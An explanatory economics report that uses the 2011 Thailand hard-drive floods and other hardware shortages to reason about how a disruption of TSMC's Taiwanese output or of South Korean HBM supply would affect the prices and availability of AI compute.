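# What past chip and hardware shortages suggest about a disruption of AI compute

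## What counts as a supply shock, and how can an old one inform a forecast for AI compute?

AI compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence. Most of it comes from AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs, which are chips built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. One company, TSMC, makes the processors for nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. An earthquake, a blockade or a war could stop that production, and the world would lose most of its supply of new AI hardware at once. No disruption of this kind has happened yet, so the closest evidence comes from smaller shortages of other hardware, such as the loss of hard-drive output in the 2011 Thailand floods and the general chip shortage that began in 2020. Those episodes can inform a forecast only if it accounts for what ran short, why, and for how long.

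### From design to server

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's accelerators. A leading design takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the AI policy institute IAPS. The foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, gives designers a kit of specifications for one manufacturing process. The design is specific to that process, so a designer who moved to another foundry would have to redo much of the physical layout.

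The foundry's factory, or fab, builds the chips on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon usually 300 millimeters across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shine a pattern onto it through a mask, etch away material along the pattern, and then repeat the process for the next layer. Building the transistors and then the metal wiring between them takes hundreds of these steps. Each layer sits on the one below, so the steps have to run in order, and a wafer takes months to finish no matter how many machines the fab owns. The finest patterns also need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes.

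An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it and ship the stacks to TSMC. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the two. A shortage of CoWoS, TSMC's version of advanced packaging, therefore holds up accelerators even when processors and memory are plentiful. The research group also estimates that HBM made up about two-thirds of an accelerator's component cost by the end of 2025.

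Server makers then mount the accelerators in machines for data centers. Taiwanese firms such as Foxconn and Wistron are prominent here too, but this step is easier to move. In *Taiwan at the Core*, Tung (2026) expects these firms to anchor a cluster of AI-server work in Texas.

How soon a disruption affects customers depends on which production steps it stops. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the processor dies (the individual chips cut from a wafer) roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. A fire in one fab would therefore affect customers about four months later. A halt across all of Taiwan would affect them sooner, because packaging plants would stop too, leaving finished dies unpackaged.

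*American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that building a new fab takes two to four years and sometimes longer. A main reason is the clean room, where a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. TSMC can build faster in Taiwan. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028. Even with strong demand, the industry's most experienced builder would need at least 15 months from the announcement to reach volume production.

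### How much depends on Taiwan and South Korea

Published figures for TSMC's market share differ a good deal, mostly because they measure different things. TSMC took a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce data in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). But foundry revenue includes cheap old chips as well as new ones. For the most advanced chips, CNAS puts TSMC's share at roughly 90%. Tung cites a lower figure of 69% from a TrendForce forecast for late 2025, which covers capacity on every process from 16 nanometers down and counts Intel as well as Samsung. Leading accelerators use processes of 3 to 5 nanometers, so the 90% figure is the one to use for them.

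TSMC already makes 4-nanometer chips outside Taiwan, at its first Arizona fab, but Taiwan's economics ministry expects about 85% of the company's advanced capacity to remain on the island in 2030. Tung, who cites the estimate, is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has a reason to emphasize the island's importance. Still, the estimate is consistent with TSMC's plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad.

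South Korea holds a similar position in memory. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung had 50% and 33% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and Micron had 18%, according to rounded estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). A disaster in South Korea could therefore stop most accelerator production even if every fab in Taiwan were intact.

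The parts also differ in how much slack there is in their supply. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon consumed over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM by value, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor wafers. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment took most of the other wafers. If one fab burned down, accelerator designers could outbid phone makers for wafers from another. They could not do the same for packaging or HBM, which have few other buyers to outbid. But the slack in wafers has shrunk. CNAS reports that TSMC has run its 3-nanometer lines near or above full planned capacity since late 2025.

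### Supply shocks, demand shocks and two kinds of price

A supply shock is a sudden fall in how much of a product can be made or delivered, while a demand shock is a sudden jump in how much buyers want. Buyers experience both as higher prices and longer lead times (the wait between order and delivery). The difference shows in the quantity sold, which falls after a supply shock but holds steady or grows in a demand shock.

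By that test the AI chip shortage of recent years is a demand shock. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and buyers still want more. A shortage like this doesn't directly show what losing a fab would do, because the fabs are intact and their owners have rising profits to expand with. After a loss, the industry has to repair the fab before it can grow. Real shortages also often combine both kinds of shock. News of a lost factory leads customers to place the same order with several suppliers, and this double ordering makes the shortage look larger than the physical loss.

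The size of a price shock also depends on which price is measured. The spot price is what a buyer pays for immediate delivery on the open market, and the contract price is what a regular customer has agreed in advance. Spot prices move within days, but they apply to buyers who failed to secure supply, so a tripled spot price does not mean that the average buyer pays three times as much. Contracts can hold prices down. In the DRAM market of late 2026, about half of all purchases fell under long-term agreements with price caps, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026), which cites TrendForce data. TrendForce gave the caps as one reason to expect smaller price rises in the fourth quarter. Contracts can also reserve the supply itself, so a newcomer may find no capacity for sale at any price, and price indexes do not record that.

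### Flow and stock

The flow of AI compute is the new hardware delivered each year, and the stock is all the hardware installed and working. A supply shock disrupts the flow. If every accelerator factory stopped tomorrow, existing data centers and AI services would keep running, but the stock would stop growing.

A halt in the supply of new chips would be a serious loss for AI because so much of the existing stock is new. That stock had passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100s by about the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and the total counts other chips in proportion to their peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI also estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so about two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. An industry used to tripling its stock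 every year would notice a halt within months.

The stock would shrink only slowly. AI hardware generally lasts several years, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the exact lifespan is disputed. Retirements have so far made little difference to the total. Owners mostly retire accelerators because better ones arrive, so without new chips they would probably keep the old ones longer. Capacity would keep rising at first, since chips already delivered take time to install.

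### Price, substitution and innovation

Markets respond to a shortage in three ways. The price rises until some buyers drop out. Buyers substitute by switching to another product, maker or design, or by getting more use out of what they own. Engineers innovate by finding new designs or methods that need less of the scarce part. Any line between "fast" and "slow" is somewhat arbitrary, but the production times above suggest where to draw it.

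| Response | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Spot prices jump within weeks and contract prices within a quarter; both fall back within a year of output recovering | Contract prices take two quarters or more to move, or prices stay high long after output recovers |
| Substitution | Buyers find replacements within about four months, before the chips already in production run out | Buyers must wait for a new chip design (a year or more) or a new fab (two to four years) |
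| Innovation | Within a year, users need clearly less hardware per task than the earlier trend would have given them | Gains arrive only after a full design cycle, or merely continue the earlier trend |

The comparison with an earlier trend matters most for innovation. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that computation per dollar has doubled roughly every two and a half years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year. An improvement of that size in the year after a shock would only match the existing trend, so crediting it to the shortage would overstate the response.

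### Two formulas

A rough estimate of the price effect needs two numbers: the share *s* of the expected quantity that is missing, and the elasticity of demand *e*, the percentage fall in quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. If the elasticity stays the same at every price, the new price divided by the old one is

price ratio = (1 − s)^(−1/e)

Suppose a flood removes 20% of the supply of some component and the elasticity is 0.5. The new price is 0.8 to the power of −2, or 1.56, times the old one, a rise of 56%. With an elasticity of 1, the price would rise by only 25%. An error in the elasticity is tolerable for small cuts but not for large ones. If the flood removed 90% of the supply, the price would reach 100 times its original level with an elasticity of 0.5, but 10 times with an elasticity of 1. Nobody has measured how accelerator buyers behave over such a range, and governments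 would probably start rationing well before the price rose a hundredfold.

The formula also leaves out inventories and price caps, and it treats demand as fixed. Elasticity usually rises over time as buyers find ways around the shortage, so a price can spike and then ease before any output returns. In a growing market, *s* must be measured against what buyers would have received without the shock, not against last year's deliveries. If sales normally grow 2.5-fold a year, a year of flat fab output leaves a shortfall of 60%.

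The other formula turns a shortfall into time:

delay in years = ln(expected level / actual level) / ln(yearly growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a country expected to have 300,000 accelerators by the end of the year but has 200,000, in a market where the stock normally triples each year. The delay is ln(1.5) / ln(3), or 0.37 years, about four and a half months. If the stock normally grew by only 20% a year, the same shortfall would mean a delay of 2.2 years. The faster the stock normally grows, the shorter the delay from a given shortfall, provided growth resumes at the old rate. During a complete halt, the delay lengthens by one day each day. If the disaster has also destroyed the capacity needed for growth, the delay keeps lengthening after production restarts.

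### When is an old shock a fair comparison?

The share of supply lost is the first thing to compare, because the increase in output needed to replace it grows much faster than the share itself. If a shock removes a quarter of the supply, the surviving makers can cover the gap by raising their output by a third. If it removes nine-tenths, they would have to make ten times as much. An episode in which rivals coped well with a small loss is therefore weak evidence about how they would cope with a large one.

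The effect of a disruption depends on how long it lasts compared with the industry's own delays. Chips already in the four-month pipeline between fab and customer can cover a stoppage of a few weeks. A year-long stoppage would exhaust that pipeline but end before new fabs could open. This may be the most difficult length, because investors will hesitate to build fabs for a shortage that might be over by the time they finish.

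It also matters whether another maker has a working product, spare capacity and a design that fits its process, or whether a different industry uses the same input and can be outbid. Inventories allow time for such changes, but the accelerator industry has little reason to hold large ones while it sells everything it makes. Epoch AI allows for stocks at Nvidia and AMD, and assumes that Google and Amazon put their own chips into use immediately. Rapid growth also shortens the time a stockpile would last. If sales grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, then a year from now a stockpile that covers three months of today's sales would cover little more than five weeks.

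Whether buyers can pay more is the hardest condition to judge. Demand for a part is very inelastic when the part is a tiny fraction of the finished product's cost, because buyers will pay almost anything to keep their own production going. By contrast, chips and the computing time to run them account for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI found a breakdown. If chip prices double, a company with a fixed chip budget can buy only half as many, which is an elasticity of exactly 1. But budgets may not be fixed. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, by CNAS's count, and investors might well provide more if they came to see scarce compute as more valuable.

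## What happened to hard-drive supply and prices after the 2011 Thailand floods?

In October 2011, floods shut factories in central Thailand that made a large share of the world's hard disk drives, then the main storage in personal computers and data centers. Within one quarter, drive shipments fell by about 29% and the average price rose by nearly as much. Because the quantity sold fell as prices rose, this was a supply shock. Like the AI chip industry, the drive industry had few makers, and they relied on the same suppliers. But the loss was far smaller than a halt of Taiwan's output would cause, and the first flooded factory was making drives again after 46 days.

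### From flood to restart

Months of heavy monsoon rain filled Thailand's rivers and reservoirs, and between October 4 and October 20 the water entered seven industrial parks north of Bangkok. Haraguchi and Lall (2013), in *Flood Risks and Impacts*, count 804 companies in these parks. The parks took between 33 and 62 days to drain.

Western Digital, the largest drive maker, suspended production at all its Thai plants in the week of October 10. The plants made about 60% of its drives and most of its sliders, the tiny parts that carry the magnetic heads over the disk. Western Digital's *WD Updates December Quarter Outlook, Reports on Recovery Effort in Thailand* (2011) reports that about six feet of water covered its Bang Pa-in site from October 15. The industrial estate was dry by November 17, main power returned on November 26, and one building restarted production on November 30. The company's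 other Thai site was then still under two feet of water.

Restarting production in one building still left output far below full capacity. Slider production did not resume until early 2012, and Western Digital aimed to regain its pre-flood capacity in the quarter ending in September 2012, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2012). The company expected to spend about $650 million that year on restoring capacity and strengthening its supply chain.

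Toshiba's Thai factory flooded too and stood idle for 114 days, although the company moved some production to the Philippines. Seagate's and Samsung's factories did not flood, but Haraguchi and Lall report that both companies cut output because they lacked parts. Nidec, which supplied more than 70% of the world's drive motors, had two subsidiaries in the flooded province of Ayutthaya, according to Evertiq. Hutchinson Technology, which made the assemblies that hold a drive's heads, also stopped work there and planned to produce more in the United States.

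These shared suppliers help explain why rivals did not fill the gap. Western Digital's shipments fell by 29 million drives, from 57.8 million in the third quarter to 28.5 million in the fourth. Shipments across the whole industry fell by about 52 million, so other companies accounted for more than two-fifths of the decline. Seagate fared best of the large makers, but its shipments still fell 8% from the previous quarter.

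### A quarter or nearly half of world capacity?

Estimates of the affected share of world hard-drive capacity ranged from a quarter to a half, mostly because reports at the time measured different things. The market research firm IDC (2011) estimated that Thailand made 40–45% of the world's drives in the first half of 2011, a figure that covers every Thai plant, flooded or not. IDC thought the water had directly hit nearly half of that capacity by early November, which would be about a fifth of the world total. A later IDC estimate, carried by PresseBox, put the directly disrupted share at 25% or more of world production.

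IHS iSuppli, another research firm, also published a figure of 25%, but it measured Thailand's share of the world's drive assembly facilities. The highest figures came from buyers. The online backup company Backblaze wrote of damage to factories that "helped produce" nearly half of the world's drives. That wording can include drives assembled elsewhere from Thai parts.

The floods most plausibly put a quarter of the world's hard-drive manufacturing capacity under water. Western Digital's Thai plants made roughly 35 million drives every three months, a fifth of the world's 175 million, and Toshiba's plant would account for some of the remaining flooded capacity. The fall in quarterly shipments is more useful for a forecast, because it includes the drives that factories that were not flooded could not finish. Estimates of that fall run from 29% to 32%. Production must have fallen further, because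 some of the drives shipped were already in makers' stock.

### Shipments, prices and the elasticity they imply

Evertiq's *HDD prices not to return to pre-flood levels until 2014* (2012) gives IHS iSuppli's figures on the recovery. The fourth-quarter shipment number below is calculated from the reported fall of 29%.

| Quarter | Drives shipped | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2011 | 173 million | $51 |
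| Fourth quarter 2011 | about 123 million | $66 |
| First quarter 2012 | 145 million | $66 |
| Second quarter 2012 (estimate) | 159 million | $65 |
| Third quarter 2012 (forecast) | 176 million | not given |

Hard-drive output recovered faster than the industry had feared. After the flood, Seagate had expected production of only 130 million drives in the first quarter of 2012 and 158 million in the second, according to Circuits Assembly. But the average price barely changed as shipments recovered.

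The price formula from the previous section, solved for the elasticity of demand, gives

e = ln(173/123) / ln(66/51) = 0.34 / 0.26 ≈ 1.3

An elasticity above 1 means total spending falls in a shortage, and spending on drives did fall, from about $8.8 billion to $8.1 billion. But the elasticity estimate is based on two data points, and several things distort it.

One is a shift in product mix toward enterprise drives, which go into servers and storage systems. These drives were 7–8% of world output and earned higher margins, so makers supplied those customers first. Western Digital shipped 26% fewer enterprise drives than a year earlier, but 44% fewer drives for computers and 54% fewer for other uses such as consumer electronics. A shift toward expensive drives raises the average price even if no single drive costs more. Correcting for it would push the elasticity above 1.3.

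Inventories and contracts distort the figure in the other direction. Computer makers could use drives they had in stock, so their purchases fell more than their use did. In a longer shortage, those stocks would run out. Many large buyers also paid negotiated prices, and Western Digital allocated drives according to customers' immediate needs and the stocks they held. The company believed industry shipments were well below demand. If some buyers were willing to pay $66 but couldn't get drives, the average price understates the scarcity, and the true elasticity was lower.

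Spot prices imply a very different elasticity. Zorinaq's *1TB Hard Drive Prices up 180% in a Month* reported the rise given in its title, and Haraguchi and Lall report increases of 80–190% for desktop drives. Combined with the same fall in shipments, that range implies an elasticity between 0.3 and 0.6. Neither estimate can safely be extended to a 90% loss of supply, because drive buyers in 2011 still received about 70% of the usual amount.

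Western Digital's accounts give some idea of how the increase reached regular customers. Its average price per drive was $69 in the flood quarter, up from $47 a year earlier. Part of the rise came from smaller discounts. Rebates and similar incentives fell from 10% of gross revenue to 1%, which alone would have raised the net price by 10%. The company sold 45% fewer drives than a year before, but its gross profit rose from $475 million to $648 million. Net income fell from $225 million to $145 million after $199 million of flood charges.

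The computer industry bore much of the shortage. IDC's worst case was a 20% cut in PC shipments in the first quarter of 2012 (Handley, 2011, *Thai floods expected to hit PC shipments into 2012*). Intel, whose processors go into those PCs, warned that the drive shortage could cost it about $1 billion of revenue in one quarter.

### What online shops charged

*The flood that caused a drought* (Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, Talavera and Vu, 2023) provides the most detailed price evidence. It uses prices that a program collected from a leading US price comparison website on the first day of each month from March 2010 to October 2012. The sample covers 17,249 products sold by 366 online retailers. Of these products, 9,707 are storage drives and the rest are processors and motherboards. Retailers paid the website for each click, so they had good reason to remove products they could not deliver. The paper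 therefore uses the number of price quotes to measure availability.

Within a month of the flood, the number of price quotes for Western Digital drives had fallen by 44%. By the fourth month it was down by nearly 60%, and the number for other makers' hard drives was down by 24%. Neither returned to its earlier level in the nine months after the flood. An earlier version of the study, Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy, Talavera and Vu (2020), reports price increases of up to 38% for Western Digital drives and 14% for rival makes within six months. Shops began raising prices in the first month, while they still had drives to sell, so their stocks did little to delay the price rise.

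To separate the flood's effect from other influences, the study compares hard drives with solid-state drives, which store data in memory chips and whose factories had not flooded. The regressions estimate how often and by how much shops changed each product's price before and after October 2011, controlling for the product's own trend, number of sellers and median price, among other things. In the six months after the flood, the share of prices that rose in a given month increased by 17.5 percentage points more for Western Digital drives than for solid-state drives. For rival hard drives, the difference was 10.6 points.

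By the fifth month, shops were again changing Western Digital prices as often and by as much as normal, though this does not show that prices had fallen back. A further test, which corrects for differences that were already developing before the flood, still shows more frequent price changes, by 15.8 percentage points over four months for Western Digital, but no clear effect on their size.

The study is an imperfect guide to the whole market. It covers retail prices, while most drives went to computer makers, and it cannot weight prices by the number of drives sold. Toshiba's factory had flooded and Seagate was short of parts, but the study treats Western Digital as the only maker that had to suspend production and attributes the price rise at its rivals to customers switching brands. Some of the 14% must reflect the rivals' own lost output, so the study probably overstates the effect of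 brand switching.

Solid-state drives did little to relieve the shortage. The number of quotes for them held steady for three months, dropped by more than 20%, and then recovered within two months. Their prices changed much less than hard-drive prices. The likely reason, which AnandTech gave at the time, is that buyers could use a solid-state drive as a small boot drive, but one large enough for file storage was prohibitively expensive. A 38% rise in hard-drive prices was too small to close that gap. Processor and motherboard prices also changed little, though fewer of these products were on offer about three months after the flood.

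### How Backblaze avoided half of the extra cost

Backblaze sold unlimited backup for $5 a month and had to add more than 50 terabytes of storage a day. Its *Farming Hard Drives* reports that the price of the 3-terabyte Hitachi drive the company normally bought rose from $129 to $349 in two weeks. Consumer external drives of the same size still cost $169 at Costco and Best Buy, so employees began buying these and taking the drives out of their cases.

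In mid-November, shops started limiting customers to two drives each. Costco later banned one Backblaze employee from buying drives at any of its stores in the San Francisco Bay Area. Backblaze then asked friends and relatives across the country to buy drives and post them to California. By mid-February 2012 it had collected about 1,800 drives this way, with a total capacity of 5.5 petabytes, enough for about 110 days at its usual rate of growth.

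Backblaze's second *Farming Hard Drives* post adds up the cost from October 2011 to September 2013:

| Case | Spending on drives | Above the expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prices keep falling as before the flood | $1.78 million | – |
| Backblaze does not change its buying | $2.92 million | $1.14 million |
| What Backblaze actually spent | $2.31 million | $0.53 million |

Substitution thus saved $0.61 million, or 54% of the extra cost. It also limited the peak price Backblaze paid. The Hitachi drive rose from 4.4 cents per gigabyte to 8.3 cents in November 2011, but Backblaze's average price never exceeded 6.4 cents. Besides making the shopping trips, Backblaze replaced Hitachi drives with models from Seagate and Western Digital. The trips probably accounted for the smaller part of the saving, since 1,800 drives at about $100 saved per drive come to only $0.18 million.

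The 54% is probably too high. The drive bills leave out staff time (one employee drove 212 miles after work to collect 46 drives), the work of opening cases, and the loss of the right to return faulty drives. The comparison also assumes that all makers' drives are equally good, but Backblaze later found that they weren't. The $2.92 million is partly hypothetical, because the Hitachi model eventually disappeared from the market.

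This substitution created hardly any new supply. Each external drive Backblaze bought at Costco was one that another customer couldn't buy. One company can avoid half of a price increase by finding a cheaper sales channel, but an entire industry can't. Similarly, an AI company that rented accelerators from a small cloud provider during a chip shortage would leave fewer for other customers.

### Why prices stayed high after output recovered

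IHS iSuppli expected shipments to pass their pre-flood level in the third quarter of 2012, but did not expect the average price to return to normal until 2014. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte returned to its September 2011 level in September 2013. Storage had been getting cheaper for decades, so only getting back to the old cost after two years was a setback. How much of that setback was due to the floods is the subject of the next section.

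Higher costs explain some of the early delay. Western Digital paid for air freight, drive heads from outside suppliers, and factories that were partly idle. These costs should have faded as production recovered, so they don't explain prices in 2013 well.

Long-term contracts kept prices high for longer. In the second quarter of 2012, more computer makers signed agreements that guaranteed them drives at about 20% above pre-flood prices. IHS iSuppli calculated that even if they stopped signing such agreements by the end of the year, the average price would have to fall 6% a quarter for about four straight quarters to return to its old level. In the previous three years, the price had not fallen that fast for even two quarters in a row. Drive makers obtained these terms even though their output was almost back to normal.

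Mergers are a likely reason prices stayed high after the floods. Seagate bought Samsung's drive business in December 2011, and Western Digital bought Hitachi's in March 2012. The two companies' combined market share rose from 62% to 85%. Western Digital had signed its agreement with Hitachi in March 2011, before the floods, so the floods did not cause this consolidation. The mergers did not cause the first price jump, which came before either was complete, but they left buyers with fewer alternatives just as supply was recovering.

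*Market Concentration and Risk-Prevention Incentives* (Nakata, Sawada and Sekiguchi, 2016) argues that the floods triggered a de facto cartel, in which the remaining makers held back output to keep prices up. Its evidence is that prices and profit margins at Western Digital and Seagate stayed above pre-flood levels for years, while industry shipments settled slightly below their pre-flood level. Higher demand alone cannot explain this, because it would have raised shipments as well as prices.

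They use a standard model of competition between a few firms, named after the economist Cournot. Each of *n* identical firms chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output grows: *P* = *α* − *βQ*. If each drive costs *c* to make, the result is

price − cost = (α − c) / (n + 1)

total output = [n / (n + 1)] × (α − c) / β

A perfect cartel acts like a single firm, so its price and output follow from setting *n*, the number of firms, to 1. The paper also cites the economist Radner, who showed that firms can sustain a cartel for a long time in a repeated game if they will settle for slightly less than the highest possible profit. Under some assumptions about demand, this is easier with fewer firms.

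However, the paper does not test a simpler explanation, which is that the mergers raised prices just by cutting the number of large makers from five to three. In the same model, that change raises the profit per drive by half and lowers output by 10% without any collusion, which matches the pattern of higher prices and slightly lower shipments. A perfect cartel among the original five firms would have cut output by 40%, far more than the slight fall that the paper describes.

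The size of the price increase is harder to explain. If Western Digital's gross margin of 19% before the flood is a fair measure of its markup, the model predicts a rise of about 10% from the mergers and 38% from a perfect cartel. The premium in the 2012 contracts was 20%. Buyers' fear of another shortage, tacit restraint by the makers, or both may explain why it exceeded the 10% predicted from the mergers. The model is too crude to settle this, partly because it assumes that the firms were the same size, which they were not.

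Backblaze wondered whether the shift from desktops and laptops to tablets had changed the drive market. Weaker demand for PCs would explain why shipments stayed low, but by itself it would have pushed prices down. Combined with the mergers, it is consistent with both low shipments and prices staying up. A higher price per drive is also weak evidence of a cartel when drive capacity keeps growing, because buyers can pay more per drive without paying more per gigabyte.

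Mergers and contracts are therefore the better-supported explanation, but the cartel remains possible. Nakata and colleagues write that proving it would take detailed micro data. Their concern about incentives holds either way, because makers that can expect to earn more after a disaster have less reason to pay for protection against one. Seagate's profit rose from $150 million to $563 million after the floods, according to Haraguchi and Lall. Buyers of high-bandwidth memory, which three companies make, could face the same problem.

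### Customers who did not recover with the factories

The recovery of factory output is also weak evidence of how the factories' customers fared. *Climate Risks and Global Value Chains* (Forslid and Sanctuary, 2023) used customs and company records for 2006 to 2013 to compare 265 Swedish manufacturers that imported from Thailand with more than 3,000 other Swedish importers. Their imports from Thailand included machinery and many kinds of electronics, so the results are not specific to hard drives.

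Imports from Thailand fell by 89% in 2011 and by about 95% in each of the next two years, relative to the comparison group. Yet Thai industrial output in March 2012 was only 10% below its level a year earlier. Sales at the half of firms that relied more on Thai goods were about 8% lower in 2012 and 7% lower in 2013, though the 2013 figure is less certain. Forslid and Sanctuary think the losses lasted because supply relationships are expensive to set up and to restore once broken.

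The estimated losses are remarkably large, at 27 kronor of missing sales for each krona of missing imports (95% confidence interval about 8 to 52). The floods may not explain all of this, although the lack of a cheap part can hold up an expensive machine. Even some firms in the more dependent half bought less than 1% of their imports from Thailand. The exposed firms also had about ten times the average sales of all importers in the data, and weak export markets in 2012 may have hurt such large firms more than others. Some of the fall in imports may also be ordinary turnover, since the study selected firms that had bought from Thailand in 2009 or 2010, and trading links often lapse.

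The comparison between types of buyer is more convincing than the total. Firms that bought a product only from Thailand imported about 70% less of it by value. Imports by firms that already bought it from several countries did not fall significantly, and in 2011 they rose. Large firms also found replacements more easily than small ones, mostly from elsewhere in Asia. Some of that business was slow to return. In a Japanese government survey cited by Haraguchi and Lall, only about a quarter of 17 companies in Thailand planned to go back fully to their original suppliers.

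## Did the floods slow the long-run fall in storage costs?

For about two years after the floods, Backblaze's disk storage got no cheaper, and when the decline resumed it was much slower than before. The slowdown continued long after the flooded factories had recovered. The evidence suggests this was more because disk technology was already getting harder to improve than because the floods had permanently slowed progress. The floods, and a wave of mergers at the same time, raised prices just as technical progress was slowing.

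### What buyers expected before 2011

The Kryder rate is the yearly percentage fall in the cost of a gigabyte of disk storage. It is named after Mark Kryder, once Seagate's chief technology officer. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* traces "Kryder's Law" to a 2005 magazine article, which held that the number of bits per square inch of disk surface, known as density, would more than double every two years. A density that doubles every two years grows 41% a year. If each disk costs the same to make, the cost per gigabyte then falls 29% a year.

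David Rosenthal, an engineer who studies the cost of keeping data for decades, recalls that in early 2011 people widely regarded Kryder rates of 30–40% as a law of nature because they had lasted 30 years. At such rates, long-term storage looked almost free. If an archive replaces its drives every five years and costs fall by 35% a year, all future replacements together cost 13% as much as the first set of drives, ignoring interest. If costs fall by 10% a year instead, the replacements cost 144% as much as the first set.

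Experts extrapolated too. In 2009, Kryder predicted that a small two-disk drive would hold more than 40 terabytes by 2020, or more than 20 per disk. Seagate's newest drives in 2026 hold 3.0–3.6 terabytes per disk.

### A two-year setback

Gwern Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law* is an early attempt to use the floods to reason about AI hardware. It examines how fragile progress in computing is, using disk prices to measure how far the floods set progress back.

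In March 2011 Gwern, as the writer is usually known, bought one of the cheapest drives on sale, which held 1.5 terabytes and cost $51. The essay assumes that prices halve every 12 months, so a drive of that size should have cost about $25 in March 2012. It actually cost $100. The price was four times what the trend implied, which is two halvings, or two years of progress. As a formula,

years behind = t + ln(new price / old price) / ln(1 / (1 − r))

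where *t* is the number of years between the two prices and *r* is the Kryder rate. With a rate of 50%, this gives 1 + ln(100/51) / ln(2), or 1.97 years. One year is the price cut that never came, and the other is the time needed to undo the doubling.

A halving every year is faster than the 30–40% annual fall that Rosenthal describes. A slower trend makes the setback longer, because costs take more time to fall back after doubling. At 35% a year, the setback would be 2.6 years. The date of the estimate is a bigger problem, because drives were still scarce in March 2012, so the estimate mixes a temporary shortage premium with any lasting loss of progress.

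Later prices are more informative. A 3-terabyte drive fell from $200 in March 2012 to $150 in August, which was in line with a halving every year. Gwern extended that trend for two more years and compared it with the cheapest drives on sale:

| Date | Predicted gigabytes per dollar | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | 26.6 | 22.3 |
| August 2013 | 40.0 | 23.3 |
| March 2014 | 53.6 | 30.0 |
| August 2014 | 79.0 | 33.0 |

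The predictions would also have been wrong if they had assumed a slower fall in prices. If prices had fallen by 30% a year from August 2012, a dollar would have bought 41 gigabytes two years later, but they actually fell by about 22% a year.

Storage prices did not fall back to their old trend after the factories recovered. Gwern had thought they might, because engineers presumably kept working during the shortage and their improvements could then have reached the shops together, making prices fall unusually fast. He doubts that chip fabs would prove much more robust than these factories.

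The essay relates this to experience curves, the common pattern in which costs fall as an industry's total past output grows. But the floods removed too little output for that to explain a two-year setback. Based on the figures in the previous section, the industry shipped about 92 million fewer drives over three quarters than it would have at its pre-flood pace, a loss of roughly seven weeks of production. If progress depended only on total past output, the floods would have delayed it by about that long.

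### Why disks were getting harder to improve

Using a graph of disk prices by Preeti Gupta of UC Santa Cruz, Rosenthal (2014) argues instead in *Talk at Seagate* that the Kryder rate had already slowed in 2010 and that the floods only reinforced the slowdown. Rosenthal blames earlier consolidation in the industry and the difficulty of moving to a new recording technology.

A hard drive stores each bit in a tiny patch of magnetic grains on a spinning disk. Drives at the time used perpendicular recording, in which the magnetization points up or down instead of lying flat, so the patches fit closer together. Fitting in still more bits requires smaller grains, but if a grain is too small, ordinary warmth can flip its magnetization and destroy the data. A material that holds its magnetization more firmly would prevent this, but the drive's write head would then be too weak to record on it.

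Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) gets around this with a laser in the head that heats a tiny spot for less than a nanosecond (TechSpot, *Seagate brings HAMR to market*). The material is easy to write while hot and holds the data once it cools.

Making such drives cheaply and in volume took far longer than Seagate had planned. Its 2008 roadmap had HAMR replacing perpendicular recording in 2009. In 2016 the company still planned to ship the first drives in 2017, according to Rosenthal's second *Talk at Seagate* (2016). His *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (2025) reports that deployment had only just begun in early 2025, 23 years after Seagate first demonstrated the technology.

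Rosenthal sees this as typical of a maturing technology. Each way of recording data improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. The smooth long-run fall in cost came from several technologies that followed this pattern in succession. Companies make the easy transitions first, so each new one costs more, and they have to keep selling each generation for longer to recover the investment.

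The explanation for the slowdown is better supported than the claim that it began in 2010. Backblaze paid 11.4 cents per gigabyte in early 2009 and a little over 4 cents just before the floods, a fall of about 30% a year, so at least one large buyer saw no clear slowdown in 2010. The technology may still have slowed by then, because makers can keep cutting prices for a while by putting more disks in each drive or accepting lower profits.

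Rosenthal's estimate of the damage also looks high. On Gupta's graph, disk storage by 2014 cost about seven times what the pre-2010 trend implied. If prices normally fell 38% a year, they would have had to stay flat for four years to end up that far above the trend. Backblaze's prices did fall over that period, and by January 2015 they were about three times what they would have been if they had fallen 30% a year from September 2011.

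### Did the mergers reduce innovation?

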